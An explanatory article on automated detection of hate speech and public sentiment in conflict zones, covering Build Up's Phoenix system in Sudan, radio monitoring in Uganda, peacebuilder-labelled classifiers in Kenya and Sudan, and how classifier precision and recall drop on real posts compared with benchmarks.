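# Automated Monitoring of Public Sentiment and Hate Speech in Conflict Zones: How It Fails and When to Act on Its Warnings

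## How automated monitoring of public mood in a conflict works

Automated monitoring of public sentiment and hate speech uses software to read more posts, broadcasts and messages than any team of people could, and to report how hostile they are. For example, the peacebuilding organisation Build Up uses a system called Phoenix to follow the war in Sudan between the national army (the Sudanese Armed Forces) and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Each month Build Up collects public posts from Facebook, X and TikTok, sorts them with the software and publishes what it finds.

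For its *Sudan Social Media Listening monthly report (July 2026)*, Build Up collected posts by following chosen accounts and searching for chosen words. It then labelled the posts for incitement to violence, expressions of solidarity, the side the author seemed to support, and hate speech, meaning speech that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic or religious one. Hate speech made up 12.15 per cent of the July material. A group of Sudanese researchers takes part in the analysis. Build Up developed Phoenix with datavaluepeople, a team of data scientists, and with Swiss government support. According to Build Up's *About Phoenix*, Phoenix has served mediators, aid organisations and UN agencies in more than 20 countries since 2020.

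### From a post to a response

*An overview of Phoenix*, a Build Up manual for mediators, describes a process of writing down a question, choosing sources, gathering posts, classifying them, and exploring the results on a dashboard. An early-warning system, which is meant to forecast violence in time to prevent or limit it, needs two further stages, an alert and a response. Every stage has its own characteristic failure.

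Monitoring starts with collecting data, and the usual fault at this stage is missing some of the channels people use. Miyashita and Sundelin's *Weapons of war* quotes the spokesperson of the UN mission in Abyei, a territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, who says that harmful rumours there spread through markets, churches and community leaders rather than hashtags. Software that read only Facebook would miss those rumours and report calm. Researchers can also lose access to data. When Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers had used to study Facebook content, Build Up promoted Phoenix as an alternative in *How social media insights shape real world peace*.

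Next, the software labels each post. Coded language often causes trouble at this step. *Understanding to intervene* (Hawke, Puig Larrauri and colleagues, 2024), a commentary by the people who build Phoenix, points out that a general hate speech detector misses local euphemisms and neutral-looking words that have become insults in a particular place.

The system then combines the labels into a count or a share for each day, week or month. These figures can change for reasons that have little to do with hostility. In its February 2026 report on Sudan, Build Up counted 22.8 per cent fewer hate speech posts than in January, but it linked the fall to the closure of accounts, including large pages on the RSF side. People kept engaging with the posts that remained.

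An alert goes out when the figure crosses a set level, called the alert threshold, or when an analyst notices something alarming. It may well come too late to be a warning. Build Up lists seven days in July 2026 on which activity spiked and pairs each with an event people were reacting to, such as a drone attack on the city of Al Dabbah, death sentences for the RSF's leaders, or a belligerent speech by its commander. Alerts triggered by those spikes would mostly have covered events already in the news.

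Somebody then has to act on the warning, and very often nobody does. Panic (2022), in *Can Emerging Technologies Lead a Revival of Conflict Early Warning/Early Action*, puts the gap between warning and action first among five things to improve in conflict early warning, a field that goes back to the 1970s. The UN mission in Mali tried to narrow the gap with a mobile app. Authorised staff reported a danger by text message or phone call, and the app immediately emailed the people who had to respond and recorded their responses.

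### Mood, hate speech and the risk of violence

A rising line on a dashboard tempts people to say that "tension is rising". That phrase covers at least three different quantities.

Automated monitoring usually measures public mood, such as how people feel about the army or a neighbouring community, through sentiment analysis, which scores a text as positive, negative or neutral, or by emotion. This covers only the people who post. Where few people have internet access, those who do may be educated city dwellers, and in some countries influential people abroad dominate the political debate online. *Information Integrity in Peacekeeping Settings* (2024), the UN Department of Peace Operations policy that binds UN peacekeeping missions, makes both points and adds that much online content is fake or manipulated. The department therefore tells missions not to treat online sentiment as "organic,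 bona fide views". It recommends regular independent opinion surveys. It also advises missions against using machine-generated sentiment analysis to evaluate their own work, and repeated this advice in *Responses, Evaluation and Reporting on the Information Environment* (2025).

The amount of hate speech is a count of texts, and it can change independently of public mood. A post that curses a general for losing a town is strongly negative but isn't hate speech. A post that celebrates the expulsion of an ethnic group is hate speech, but a sentiment program may score it as positive because its tone is cheerful. A few very active accounts can also raise the count while everyone else's mood stays the same.

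The risk of violence is the chance that somebody will attack people in a given place within a given time. Writing about Sudan, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes hate speech, a tool of incitement and polarisation, from the killing, rape and looting of the war itself. It is doubtful how much of the risk a text can reveal. The UN uses the six-part Rabat threshold test to judge whether a statement amounts to incitement. The test considers: the social and political context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the statement, how far it spread, and how likely and imminent the harm is. Only the content and form are in the text. Software can estimate the spread from shares and views, but judging the rest requires somebody who knows the place.

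Hostile talk online and physical violence may still be related. The Thomson Foundation, a media development organisation, found in its study *Information Manipulation in Sudan* that hate speech campaigns had preceded military operations in many instances, which is a good reason to watch for them. Yet Hawke and colleagues, who have a strong interest in showing that hostile talk comes first, still treat it as an open question whether it comes before or after physical violence.

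### How a classifier decides

A classifier is a program that puts each text into a category, such as hate speech or not hate speech. Current systems use keyword lists, trained classifiers or prompted large language models, often in combination.

A keyword list is the simplest method. The analyst writes down words, and the program labels every post that contains them. Build Up's *Keyword text classifier* explains that if the analyst types *war on terror* into one box, the program labels any post with all three words in any order, including "This war is terror on Earth". Quotation marks restrict it to the exact phrase, and a post needs to match only one of the boxes. Users tend to confuse this with collecting by keyword, which determines what enters the data, whereas the classifier labels posts that are already there. A list has the advantage that anybody can read it and see why the program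 flagged a post. An analyst can also start from an existing list, such as the multilingual hate-term database Hatebase. But Build Up warns that the method will almost certainly flag some posts wrongly and miss others, and that it can become useless when a hate term also has an everyday meaning.

To train a classifier, people label some posts by hand, and a program adjusts numerical weights until its output matches their labels as closely as possible. The simplest kind, a "bag of words" model, counts the words in a post, ignoring their order, multiplies each count by that word's weight and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Posts above a cut-off, perhaps 0.5, get the label. More elaborate models such as BERT represent each word by numbers that depend on the words around it, which helps to separate an insult from a post that quotes the insult to condemn it. Labelling takes the most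 work. Hawke and colleagues expect to find only 20 to 100 relevant posts among the 2,000 to 5,000 that their annotators can realistically label, and they regard 100 as the minimum for a reliable classifier. At the low end of that range, where one post in a hundred is relevant, annotators would have to read about 10,000 posts to find 100. A classifier also works well only on posts that resemble its examples. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in Bangla, models trained on tidy, formal datasets perform poorly on the dialects and informal spelling of real posts. Bangla has well over 200 million speakers but is still a low-resource language, meaning that little digitised and labelled text exists to train software on.

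To use a large language model, the analyst writes a prompt in ordinary words that contains a definition of hate speech, the post, and a request for a yes or no answer. The model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, calculates how probable each possible answer is and outputs a likely one. The analyst can start without labelled examples, though checking the answers requires some, and can change the category by rewriting a sentence. But nobody can point to the word that decided the result, as they could with a word list. A small change in the prompt's wording can also change the answers, and results depend on how much of the language the model has learned. Analysts can also train the model further. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters), compares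 plain prompting with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on labelled posts and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### Counting the errors

The same few measures describe the mistakes that all these classifiers make. In an invented example, a classifier and careful human readers go through the same 1,000 posts.

| | Really hate speech | Really not hate speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
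| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of all the posts that really are hate speech: 100 of 1,000, or 10 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hate speech: 80 of 125, or 64 per cent.
- Recall is the share of the real hate speech that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80 per cent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of the other posts that the classifier wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5 per cent.
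- F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71.

People easily confuse precision with the false-positive rate. The classifier here wrongly flags only 5 per cent of harmless posts, but more than a third of its flags are wrong because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones nine to one. Precision drops further as hate speech gets rarer. The share of correct decisions is also a poor guide. This classifier is right about 935 posts in 1,000, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 900.

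Researchers often quote F1 because it is convenient for ranking classifiers, but it doesn't show whether a classifier's mistakes are mostly false flags or missed posts. Raising the cut-off for flagging a post usually means fewer false flags and more missed posts, and lowering it does the reverse. Which is better depends on who will act on the result.

### Who uses these systems, and for what

UN peacekeeping missions have the most formal monitoring arrangements. Since 16 December 2024, the UN Department of Peace Operations has required them to monitor the main online media and actors regularly, preferably every day, and to pass on anything that threatens civilians or UN staff to the colleagues responsible for human rights, protection and security. Murillo, writing from the department's Information Integrity Unit, says this monitoring can inform decisions such as sending more patrols to an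 area at risk, reporting fake accounts to platforms, and pressing for investigations of people who spread hate speech. The unit is developing its own platform, which will cover X, Facebook, YouTube and radio. In a 2025 survey that Miyashita and Sundelin cite, 76 per cent of peacekeepers felt that false information had a moderate to severe effect on their safety. The Security Council took up new tools for early warning on 24 November 2026, six days after the first meeting of an informal expert group on technology, as allAfrica's *Security Council Live* (2026) reported.

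Aid bodies mostly want to know which rumours they have to answer. CDAC, a network that coordinates communication with people in crises, described in *Flooding the zone* (2026) how inauthentic networks spread disinformation about Sudan and target humanitarians. These networks are groups of accounts run together to look like independent people. CDAC wants aid agencies to treat information as part of the humanitarian response and to invest in correcting falsehoods quickly.

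Non-governmental groups use monitoring to plan campaigns, dialogue meetings and mediation. The Youth Citizens Observers Network, a Sudanese group, analysed more than 22,000 posts from October 2025 to study how tribal identity relates to incitement, according to allAfrica's *Sudan War Has Transformed the Tribe Into a Digital Political Actor* (2025). Build Up published two reports on Somalia in 2026, one on the online debate about elections. Unlike outside monitors, social media platforms hold all the posts and can remove them, show them to fewer people or close the accounts behind them. Many have recently loosened their rules, as Miyashita and Sundelin note, which leaves more for outsiders to monitor.

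Armed forces want warning of attacks and of shifts in local opinion. The Peace Operations Training Institute (2026) offers a course on hate speech and disinformation for UN military and police units, and companies sell software for the same purpose. Kolb and Starz argue for using such software in *Real-time conflict monitoring using artificial intelligence for peace operations*, and both work for a firm that supplies it. An army fighting in the war could use the same software to find its critics. Build Up approves each applicant for a Phoenix account, but the code is open source, so anyone with the skill can install it.

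## Choosing what to detect, collecting posts and labelling them

The first step in setting up a monitoring system is deciding what it should detect. Build Up tells users of Phoenix to begin with a problem statement explaining why they want the analysis. One of its examples is to map local hate speech in coastal and northern Kenya, showing who uses it and for what purpose. Another is to study how Yemenis express their ethnic and religious identities on social media. The Kenyan project would need labels for hostility, a list of ethnic insults and a way to link posts to places. The Yemeni project could do without the list of insults, since most people who mention their religion or tribe aren't attacking anyone.

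### What to look for

Organisations with enough money have often bought commercial software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Build Up and datavaluepeople, reports that peacebuilders found these products fell short because they were designed mainly for marketing, brand monitoring and audience segmentation. A sentiment score tells a company tolerably well whether people like its product. In 2018 a team at SIPA, Columbia University's school of international affairs, advised the UN that software could do something similar for peacebuilding by automatically organising material from radio, social media and the internet into "sentiment reports".

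Negative sentiment is a poor sign of hate speech in a war, because nearly everybody is unhappy about something. On 5 June 2024 the RSF attacked Wad al-Nura, a village in Sudan's Al-Jazeera state, and killed at least 100 civilians. Abualfatah and Bastati (2026), in *Sudan's Digital Battleground*, a Build Up report, found that daily posts rose from 13,000 to 58,000 the next day. Some people shared videos of the burials, and others called for revenge on whole ethnic groups. Both kinds of post would lower a sentiment score. A cheerful tone can also hide hostility. The report's examples of RSF propaganda include the line "Shandi girls, get ready for the wedding!" Shandi is a town on the army's side of the war, and in a conflict where rape is widespread, the line reads as a threat.

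Hate speech is a better target, if the team first agrees on a definition. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) lists several incompatible labelling schemes. Some researchers sort posts into hate speech, offensive speech (insults or profanity that do not attack anyone for belonging to a protected group) and neither. Others look only for hatred of immigrants and women. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) points out that the labelling rules of one widely used dataset count any post with a racist or sexist slur as hateful, which blurs the line between hateful and merely offensive posts.

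Posts are harder to label in war because people attack armed groups and ethnic groups together. One post in Abualfatah and Bastati's collection says that the only good Janjaweed is a dead one. Janjaweed is an older name for the militias that became the RSF, so on a strict reading the author is threatening fighters. But another post in the collection describes the RSF as the militias of the Rizeigat and Misseriya, two Arab tribes with many civilian members. Labellers need a written rule for such cases so that they label them consistently.

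Polarisation is a broader target. Hawke and colleagues define attitude polarisation as a shift towards stereotyping, vilifying or dehumanising other people, or treating them as interchangeable members of a group. This covers posts that divide people into "us" and "them" without using slurs. It also covers much ordinary political argument, since the guidelines list absolute words such as "always" and "never", and a lack of empathy, among the signs. To keep the results relevant, they propose running two classifiers together, one that finds posts about the groups in the conflict and one that finds polarising language.

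Calls to violence are closest to the harm that early warning is meant to prevent, but they are rare. Abualfatah and Bastati found hate speech in 2.73 per cent of the Facebook posts they collected and incitement to violence in 1.13 per cent. A classifier for incitement therefore has fewer examples to learn from, and the line about Shandi shows that a threat need not contain any violent words. For early warning, it is probably best to label hate speech and calls to violence separately, since calls to violence may need a response the same day. Sentiment can serve as background information.

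### Whose speech the system collects

Keyword searches and account lists miss different posts. A keyword search can find people the analysts didn't know about, but only if they use a word on the list. An account list captures everything those accounts publish, including euphemisms nobody thought to search for, but only from people the analysts already knew about. Abualfatah and Bastati collected 3.97 million X posts by keyword, 42,300 TikTok videos from a list of accounts, and 147,000 Facebook posts using both methods. If TikTok appears more hateful than X in their data, the difference may come from how the posts were collected.

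Academic datasets show how the way posts are collected can bias a classifier. Fewer than 3 per cent of tweets are hateful, so researchers have mostly searched for hateful words to find enough examples. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites the objection that this biases the results towards those words. In the dataset with the rule about slurs, two users wrote 65 per cent of the hate speech, and "football" and "announcer" were among the words most closely associated with it. A classifier trained on that dataset has partly learned those users' writing styles and sports vocabulary.

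Monitoring only one platform can miss one side of a war. Pro-army accounts produced about 58 per cent of the Facebook content that Abualfatah and Bastati examined, while RSF content was largely absent, most likely because Meta had taken it down. The RSF had its strongest presence on TikTok. Someone monitoring only Facebook would have found hatred mainly from supporters of the army.

Monitoring three platforms still leaves gaps. The French research institute Ifri (2026) identifies live streamers and YouTubers as the two main types of content creator in Sudan's propaganda war. Build Up's collection did not include YouTube, and software that reads text can do little with a live stream unless somebody transcribes it. CMI, a Norwegian research institute, reports that the factions also compete on WhatsApp and Telegram. Outsiders can't search a private WhatsApp group, so they have to join it or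 ask members to donate messages, and both raise questions of consent and safety.

Analysts can also misjudge where posts come from, because people abroad can dominate a country's online debate. Abualfatah and Bastati classified posts by the regions they mention, which shows what a post is about but not whether its author lives in Khartoum or London. Most posts also don't state the author's sex or age. Across Africa, fewer women than men use the internet, and young people use it more than older people. Opinion pollsters correct for such gaps by giving more weight to the groups they have under-sampled, but an analyst can't do this without knowing which group each author belongs to.

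Blackouts also distort the picture, because a place without a connection looks calm. The Wad al-Nura massacre went viral in a way that other atrocities of the period did not, and Abualfatah and Bastati give stable internet access as one reason. Al-Jazeera state accounted for 20 per cent of the hate speech posts they found around the massacre, against 5.3 per cent over the whole year. Had the village been offline, residents could not have published videos of the burials in real time, and much of that surge might never have appeared. Sudan's mobile networks went down almost completely in early February 2024, the month the collection begins. An analyst should keep a log of such outages and mark the affected days as missing data rather than as zeros.

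Monitoring also misses people because of the languages they use and how they write them. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026) reports that Joola speakers in Senegal rarely write the language but do use it on local radio. Few speakers of the country's national languages follow the official spelling on social media, and some write Wolof or Pulaar in an Arabic-based script as well as in Latin letters. A search for one spelling of an insult will therefore miss posts that spell it differently.

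All of this depends on platforms letting people collect posts. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists who build tools for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua for *Think Outside the Data*. The academics among them said their access had steadily shrunk. In 2018 and 2019, Twitter's free data service reached back only two weeks. Meta, X and Reddit have since blocked scrapers (programs that copy posts from web pages) and restricted their official data services, and TikTok has offered its service only to researchers in the United States and Europe. Some interviewees turned to copying posts by hand, surveying communities or asking for donated WhatsApp messages, which was slow and produced small, inconsistent datasets. Others stopped studying online harm in their regions.

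### Listening to the radio in Uganda

UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation initiative, made the best-documented attempt to reach people who are offline. In Uganda's 2014 census, 55 per cent of households gave radio as their main source of information, 20 per cent word of mouth and only 7 per cent the internet. Listeners phone in to talk shows to complain, argue and pass on news. *Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda* (Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis, 2017) explains how Global Pulse's laboratory in Kampala listened to these programmes.

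The team put small, cheap computers with FM receivers in Kampala, where the main language is Luganda, and in the northern city of Gulu, where it is Acholi. Software filtered out the music, and a speech recogniser turned the talk into text, getting about 50% of words right in Luganda and 60% in Acholi. It was more accurate for newsreaders than for callers, who speak fast over poor phone lines and were the people the project most wanted to hear.

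Next the software searched the text for topics, using a filter with three word lists for each one. A passage had to contain at least one word from the first list, words from the second gave it extra weight, and words from the third ruled it out. The health filter, for example, looked for the Luganda words for "doctor" and "medicine". It gave extra weight to *obulamu* (health or life) but rejected *okulya obulamu*, literally "eating life", which means enjoying oneself. This can work even when the recogniser gets half the words wrong, because people discussing a topic usually use several related words.

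Analysts then listened to the original audio of the matches. By the time of the report they had checked 80,166, and about 96 per cent were irrelevant. More than 18,000 came from advertisements. The filters had a precision of roughly 4 per cent, so staff listened to about 25 clips for each relevant one. The team fully transcribed, translated and categorised 873 of the relevant matches.

It is harder to tell how much the filters missed. The only recall figure is for a charity's campaign song. The software, trained to recognise the song, caught 23 of 34 broadcasts with no false alarms, and the team suspected that weak reception explained some of the misses. A song is the same every time, so recall for spontaneous talk may well have been lower. A search for talk about malaria, the country's leading cause of death, found few discussions. Luganda has no separate word for the disease and uses the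 word for "fever".

The project reached people whom social media would have missed, but it had its own biases. Men phoned in far more often than women, and middle-aged and elderly men more often than young ones. Calls cost money, which can deter the poorest. Callers may also avoid a subject for fear of retribution, which is a serious weakness if the subject is an armed group.

In August 2016 the team picked up talk and rumours on air that cholera had broken out in the north's refugee settlements, two days ahead of the government's announcement. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis report this one success but not how many other rumours proved false, which someone designing an alert would need to know. Their study of attitudes to refugees from South Sudan is closer to conflict monitoring. It found a high degree of acceptance when the influx began, along with worries about disease, farmland and firewood.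 The analysts had to sort those opinions by hand because the topics and feelings were too varied for the software.

Engineers have since tried to search speech directly for the sound of chosen words, which avoids the need for a full transcript. *Feature exploration for almost zero-resource ASR-free keyword spotting* (2018) describes a Luganda version built from recordings of just 18 keywords, and *Automatic Speech Recognition for Humanitarian Applications in Somali* (2018) describes work to extend the Ugandan system to Somali. A later team searched recordings from three Kenyan stations for real hate speech keywords. Its paper, *Towards hate speech detection in low-resource languages* (2023), warns that a keyword match doesn't show that a clip is hate speech, since "do not kill your neighbour" contains "kill", so human moderators would have to judge each clip.

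### Labelling with peacebuilders in Kenya and Sudan

Hired workers often label the posts used to train a text classifier, applying categories that somebody else has written. Build Up and datavaluepeople instead recruited peacebuilders, six in Kenya and five in Sudan, who helped define the problem, write the rules and label the posts. The Kenyans came from civil society, the media and government bodies, including the National Cohesion and Integration Commission. The Sudanese group included a human rights investigator, election observers and youth movement activists. The Kenyans chose to look for polarisation and the Sudanese for hate speech.

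Cheboi and colleagues drew random samples of 10,633 posts in Kenya and 8,746 in Sudan, the latter from more than a million posts gathered over a year. At least three people independently labelled each post as "not", "potentially" or "definitely" in the category. They could also flag features such as dehumanisation and mark doubtful posts for discussion. Posts that seemed to belong in the category then went to the rest of the group for confirmation. Tied posts received the lower label, so two votes for "not" and two for "potentially" made a post "not".

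The team chose the tie rule so that its totals would be a lower bound. The extra review also biases the totals downward, because a hateful post that the first three readers missed would normally be reviewed again only if someone had marked it as doubtful.

Before training, the team set aside 4,980 labelled posts in Kenya and 4,645 in Sudan as a test set. Because these posts came from the same random draw, hate speech was about as rare among them as in the whole collection. A test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts would have made precision look much higher. However, the random draw can't correct for gaps in the collection.

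The remaining posts were used to train a BERT-type classifier. In Sudan, 349 of the 4,101 training posts (8.5 per cent) were positive. In Kenya, only 70 of 5,653 (1.2 per cent) were positive, fewer than the 100 examples that Hawke and colleagues regard as the minimum.

The table compares the new classifiers with existing ones on the same test sets. Precision and recall refer to the hateful or polarising posts.

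| Test set | Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 355 hateful posts in 4,645 | New Sudanese classifier | 0.425 | 0.388 |
| | First generic Arabic hate speech model | 0.289 | 0.263 |
| | Second generic Arabic hate speech model | 0.225 | 0.241 |
| | The peacebuilders' earlier keyword list | 0.131 | 0.099 |
| Kenya, 64 polarising posts in 4,980 | New Kenyan classifier | 0.370 | 0.156 |
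| | Generic multilingual polarisation model | 0.244 | 0.328 |
| | Generic English polarisation model | 0.065 | 0.578 |

In Sudan the new classifier clearly beat the alternatives. At these rates it would find about 138 of the 355 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 187 others. The keyword list would find about 35 and wrongly flag more than 230. Abualfatah and Bastati's older figure of 2.73 per cent also came from keyword lists. If their lists performed similarly, most of the posts they counted weren't hate speech, and they missed most of the real hate speech.

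The scores are still low in absolute terms. The F1 of 0.673 that Cheboi and colleagues emphasise is the average of the score for hate speech and the score for everything else, which is much easier to get right. For hate speech alone, F1 is about 0.41. The classifier labels about 92.0 per cent of the posts correctly, slightly below the 92.4 per cent that a program would reach by never flagging anything. Early in training, the model apparently did flag nothing, because its scores after the first two passes through the data are those of a program that labels every post harmless.

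The Kenyan classifier did worse. Its scores imply that it flagged 27 posts and that 10 of them were among the 64 polarising posts in the test set. The multilingual model, which had not been trained on this Kenyan material, flagged 86 posts, found 21 of the 64, and had the better F1 (0.635 against 0.606). The English model found 37 but flagged 572 posts. With so few polarising posts, a handful either way would change the comparison. The Kenyan classifier was more cautious, but these results don't support the idea that it was better overall.

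Cheboi and colleagues conclude that involving peacebuilders helped improve the models, which may be true, but their experiment can't show it. The Sudanese classifier had other advantages over the generic Arabic ones. Its training posts came from the same collection as the test posts, and the same people labelled both sets using the same definition. To isolate the effect of the peacebuilders, researchers would have to give the same posts to hired labellers, train a second classifier on their labels and compare the two. The Sudanese result does show that a few thousand carefully labelled local posts can produce a classifier much better than the word list the team had been using.

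### Words that change their meaning

People who spread hatred change their vocabulary, often to get past moderators. By the time of the Sudanese project, people were using the Arabic term for "the wonderful ones" in ethnic hate speech. A generic classifier would take it for praise, and so would a native Arabic speaker who had not followed the online argument closely.

A Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that the words used to spread hatred in Kenya changed between elections. During the 2007–08 election crisis people used *madoadoa* ("spots"), and in the 2022 election they used *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), taken from a popular song. The specialist could not study the change properly because researchers had access to neither the old posts nor the recent ones.

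A word list therefore reflects the language in use when it was written. PeaceTech Lab's *Sudan Hate Speech Lexicon* dates from the transitional government, before the present war, so it can't contain insults the war has produced. Abualfatah and Bastati supplemented existing Arabic lists with terms from interviews. They explain, for instance, that *Dinari* is now a racist term for people from tribes in the north and centre of Sudan.

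Cheboi and colleagues warn that a trained classifier may also be out of date within months, though they give no measurement of how fast its accuracy falls. They published the Sudanese model in January 2026, so if they are right, some of its vocabulary is probably out of date. They recommend continuing to label new posts and staying in touch with people who notice new terms.

To save annotators' time, Hawke and colleagues tested active learning, in which a simple classifier learns while a person labels and mostly selects the posts it is least confident about for that person to label. This is a good way to collect examples of hostility that the classifier already partly recognises, but it can miss new code words. The classifier may be highly confident that "the wonderful ones" is harmless, and so will seldom select posts that contain it. The method includes some high-confidence posts to catch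 such errors, but a small random sample every month, read by somebody who follows the conversation, would be a more dependable check. It would also provide an up-to-date test set, which a selection of difficult posts can't do.

### Disagreement and distress

Labellers often disagree about what is hateful. Ayele, Yimam and Biemann (2022) had three crowd workers label each of 5,267 Amharic tweets from periods of unrest in Ethiopia. Agreement was only 0.34 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote decided each final label, so the label doesn't show whether the workers were unanimous, and for many tweets one of the three must have disagreed.

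A labeller who disagrees with the majority sometimes knows more than the others. One Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that hired labellers, who are usually men, would rate the comment "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, while women who had suffered harassment recognised it as part of a campaign. Other disagreements come from differences in dialect. An expert on Swahili cited a word that means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in others. An industry specialist said that their company had given Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand.

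Build Up's groups met online to discuss the posts they disagreed on most. People with different jobs and histories had to explain how they reached opposite conclusions, and many considered these sessions among the most valuable parts of the project. Cheboi and colleagues advise against settling such disagreements by majority vote. They calculated agreement after every round but do not report the scores, so readers can't tell how consistent the labels were.

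Several participants said reading the posts was heavier than they had expected, and some said it changed how they used social media afterwards. Others found the work absorbing, and one said, "I love it." The Sudanese participants were reading about an active war in their own country, at times just after an atrocity. They concluded that trauma and political conviction inevitably affect judgement and that unbiased labelling was not achievable. One of them lowered her rating of how likely she was to use such tools from five to three, citing the poor quality of Arabic training data for conflict settings and the need for rigorous human oversight.

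Cheboi and colleagues recommend shorter sessions, support for labellers' wellbeing and time for labellers to talk about what they have read. Many projects lack the money for these measures. Academic researchers in Shahid and colleagues' study often relied on undergraduates to label hateful material and could offer them no mental health support.

### Whether more data is enough

Shahid and colleagues argue that collecting and labelling more text won't be enough to fix poor performance in low-resource languages, because the tools are designed as if other languages worked like English.

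Their clearest example is how language models split words into fragments, usually chosen because their letters often occur together. This works well for English, but in Quechua a single word can be a whole phrase. For example, *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", consists of *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (the future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A splitter that cuts in the wrong places gives the model meaningless fragments. A Quechua linguist reported much better results after switching to a splitter based on the language's grammar.

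Programs that reduce words to their roots can turn a Tamil word common in sexual harassment into the word for "sprout", which the classifier then ignores. Language detectors fail on posts that mix two languages, as many people do when they write. Some ready-made tools also apply foreign judgements. A Swahili researcher complained that Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, applied American standards to "fat", which can be a compliment in Africa, and to "dawg", which Americans use for a friend but which is disrespectful in Kenya. Adding training examples without changing these tools would leave many of the faults in place. The interviewees thought companies had little reason to redesign the tools for countries that bring in little revenue.

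The interviews are persuasive about where errors arise, but they can't establish how much each one matters, because they yield examples and not error rates. Some of the criticisms also concern ageing technology. BERT-type classifiers and large language models don't need words reduced to their roots, though they still split them into fragments. The multilingual models the interviewees criticised, such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, are several years old.

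The Sudanese result is the best reply available here. Cheboi and colleagues kept a standard type of model but changed the data, and both precision and recall were well above those of the generic models. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech data in African languages, warns that tools may fail if their makers leave local people out of data collection and labelling. However, Arabic has much more text and many more tools available than Quechua, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

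The Kenyan results don't fully support either position. The generic model that outscored the local one was built on XLM-RoBERTa, the kind of model that Shahid and colleagues' interviewees found so weak, but the local classifier had only 70 positive examples to learn from. An organisation with a similar budget would do well to label its random test set first and try existing models on it, to see whether training its own is worth months of labelling.

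## Testing a classifier on the posts it will actually meet

The published score for a hate speech classifier nearly always comes from a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled posts that research teams use to compare classifiers. An aid agency or peacekeeping mission will instead run the classifier on whatever people in one place post that month, and it can do several times worse there.

Classifiers perform better on benchmarks than on ordinary traffic because most benchmarks were built by searching for hateful words, so they contain far more hate. The test posts also usually come from the same collection as the training posts.

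### The same programs on random tweets

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how big the difference is in *HATEDAY*. They took all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, removed the retweets, and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages, including Arabic, and for each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three agreed on 93.4 per cent of them, but high agreement is to be expected when nearly every tweet is harmless.

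The team scored the programs by average precision, which measures how well a program ranks hateful posts above the others. The program gives every post a score, and the posts are listed from highest to lowest. At each hateful post, the team works out what share of the posts so far are hateful, and average precision is the mean of those shares. If two posts in a list of ten are hateful and they come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 75 per cent. A list in random order scores about the same as the prevalence.

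On academic datasets the programs reached 40 per cent on average. On the random tweets they reached 9.4 per cent.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. Average precision falls as hate gets rarer, even if the program is just as good at telling hateful posts from harmless ones, and only 0.7 per cent of the random tweets were hateful. A random order would score about 0.7, so 9.4 is some 13 times better than chance. That's little comfort to somebody who has to act on the flags, though. Even the best program for each language or country never got precision and recall above 50 per cent at the same time. (Neither did the Sudanese classifier that peacebuilders helped to train.)

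Many of the false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. These made up about a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample, and they outnumbered hateful tweets everywhere, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. A benchmark that leaves most of them out makes detection look much easier than it is. Other false alarms quoted someone else's hate speech or were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation.

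The programs also tended to miss hatred aimed at women and at political groups. In two thirds of the samples, political hatred was much more common on Twitter than in the academic datasets. Tonneau and colleagues found that programs did better where the groups covered by the academic datasets more closely matched the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no clear relation to performance. These findings are tentative because there were only 12 samples, but they are useful for anyone working on a war. A big general Arabic dataset may contain very little hatred of the Rizeigat, for example.

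In Nigeria, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets, with a similar definition of hate speech, had an average precision of 30.9 per cent, against 8.6 for Google's Perspective API. Perspective was the best program available in nearly all the other samples.

Two large language models in the comparison, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, did worse than the specialised classifiers. The team used small versions from 2024 because it had limited computing power. Their scores give almost no information about what larger or newer models can do.

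### Using the scores to decide what people read

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), by the HateDay team and three others, uses a larger sample of tweets from the same day. Three native speakers labelled each of the 540,000 tweets. The sample has 30,000 random tweets for each language and country, plus 15,000 drawn to favour those with more likes, replies and shares. Among the random tweets in the eight languages, an average of 0.29 per cent were hateful, and 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000, were violent hate, such as a call to kill members of a group.

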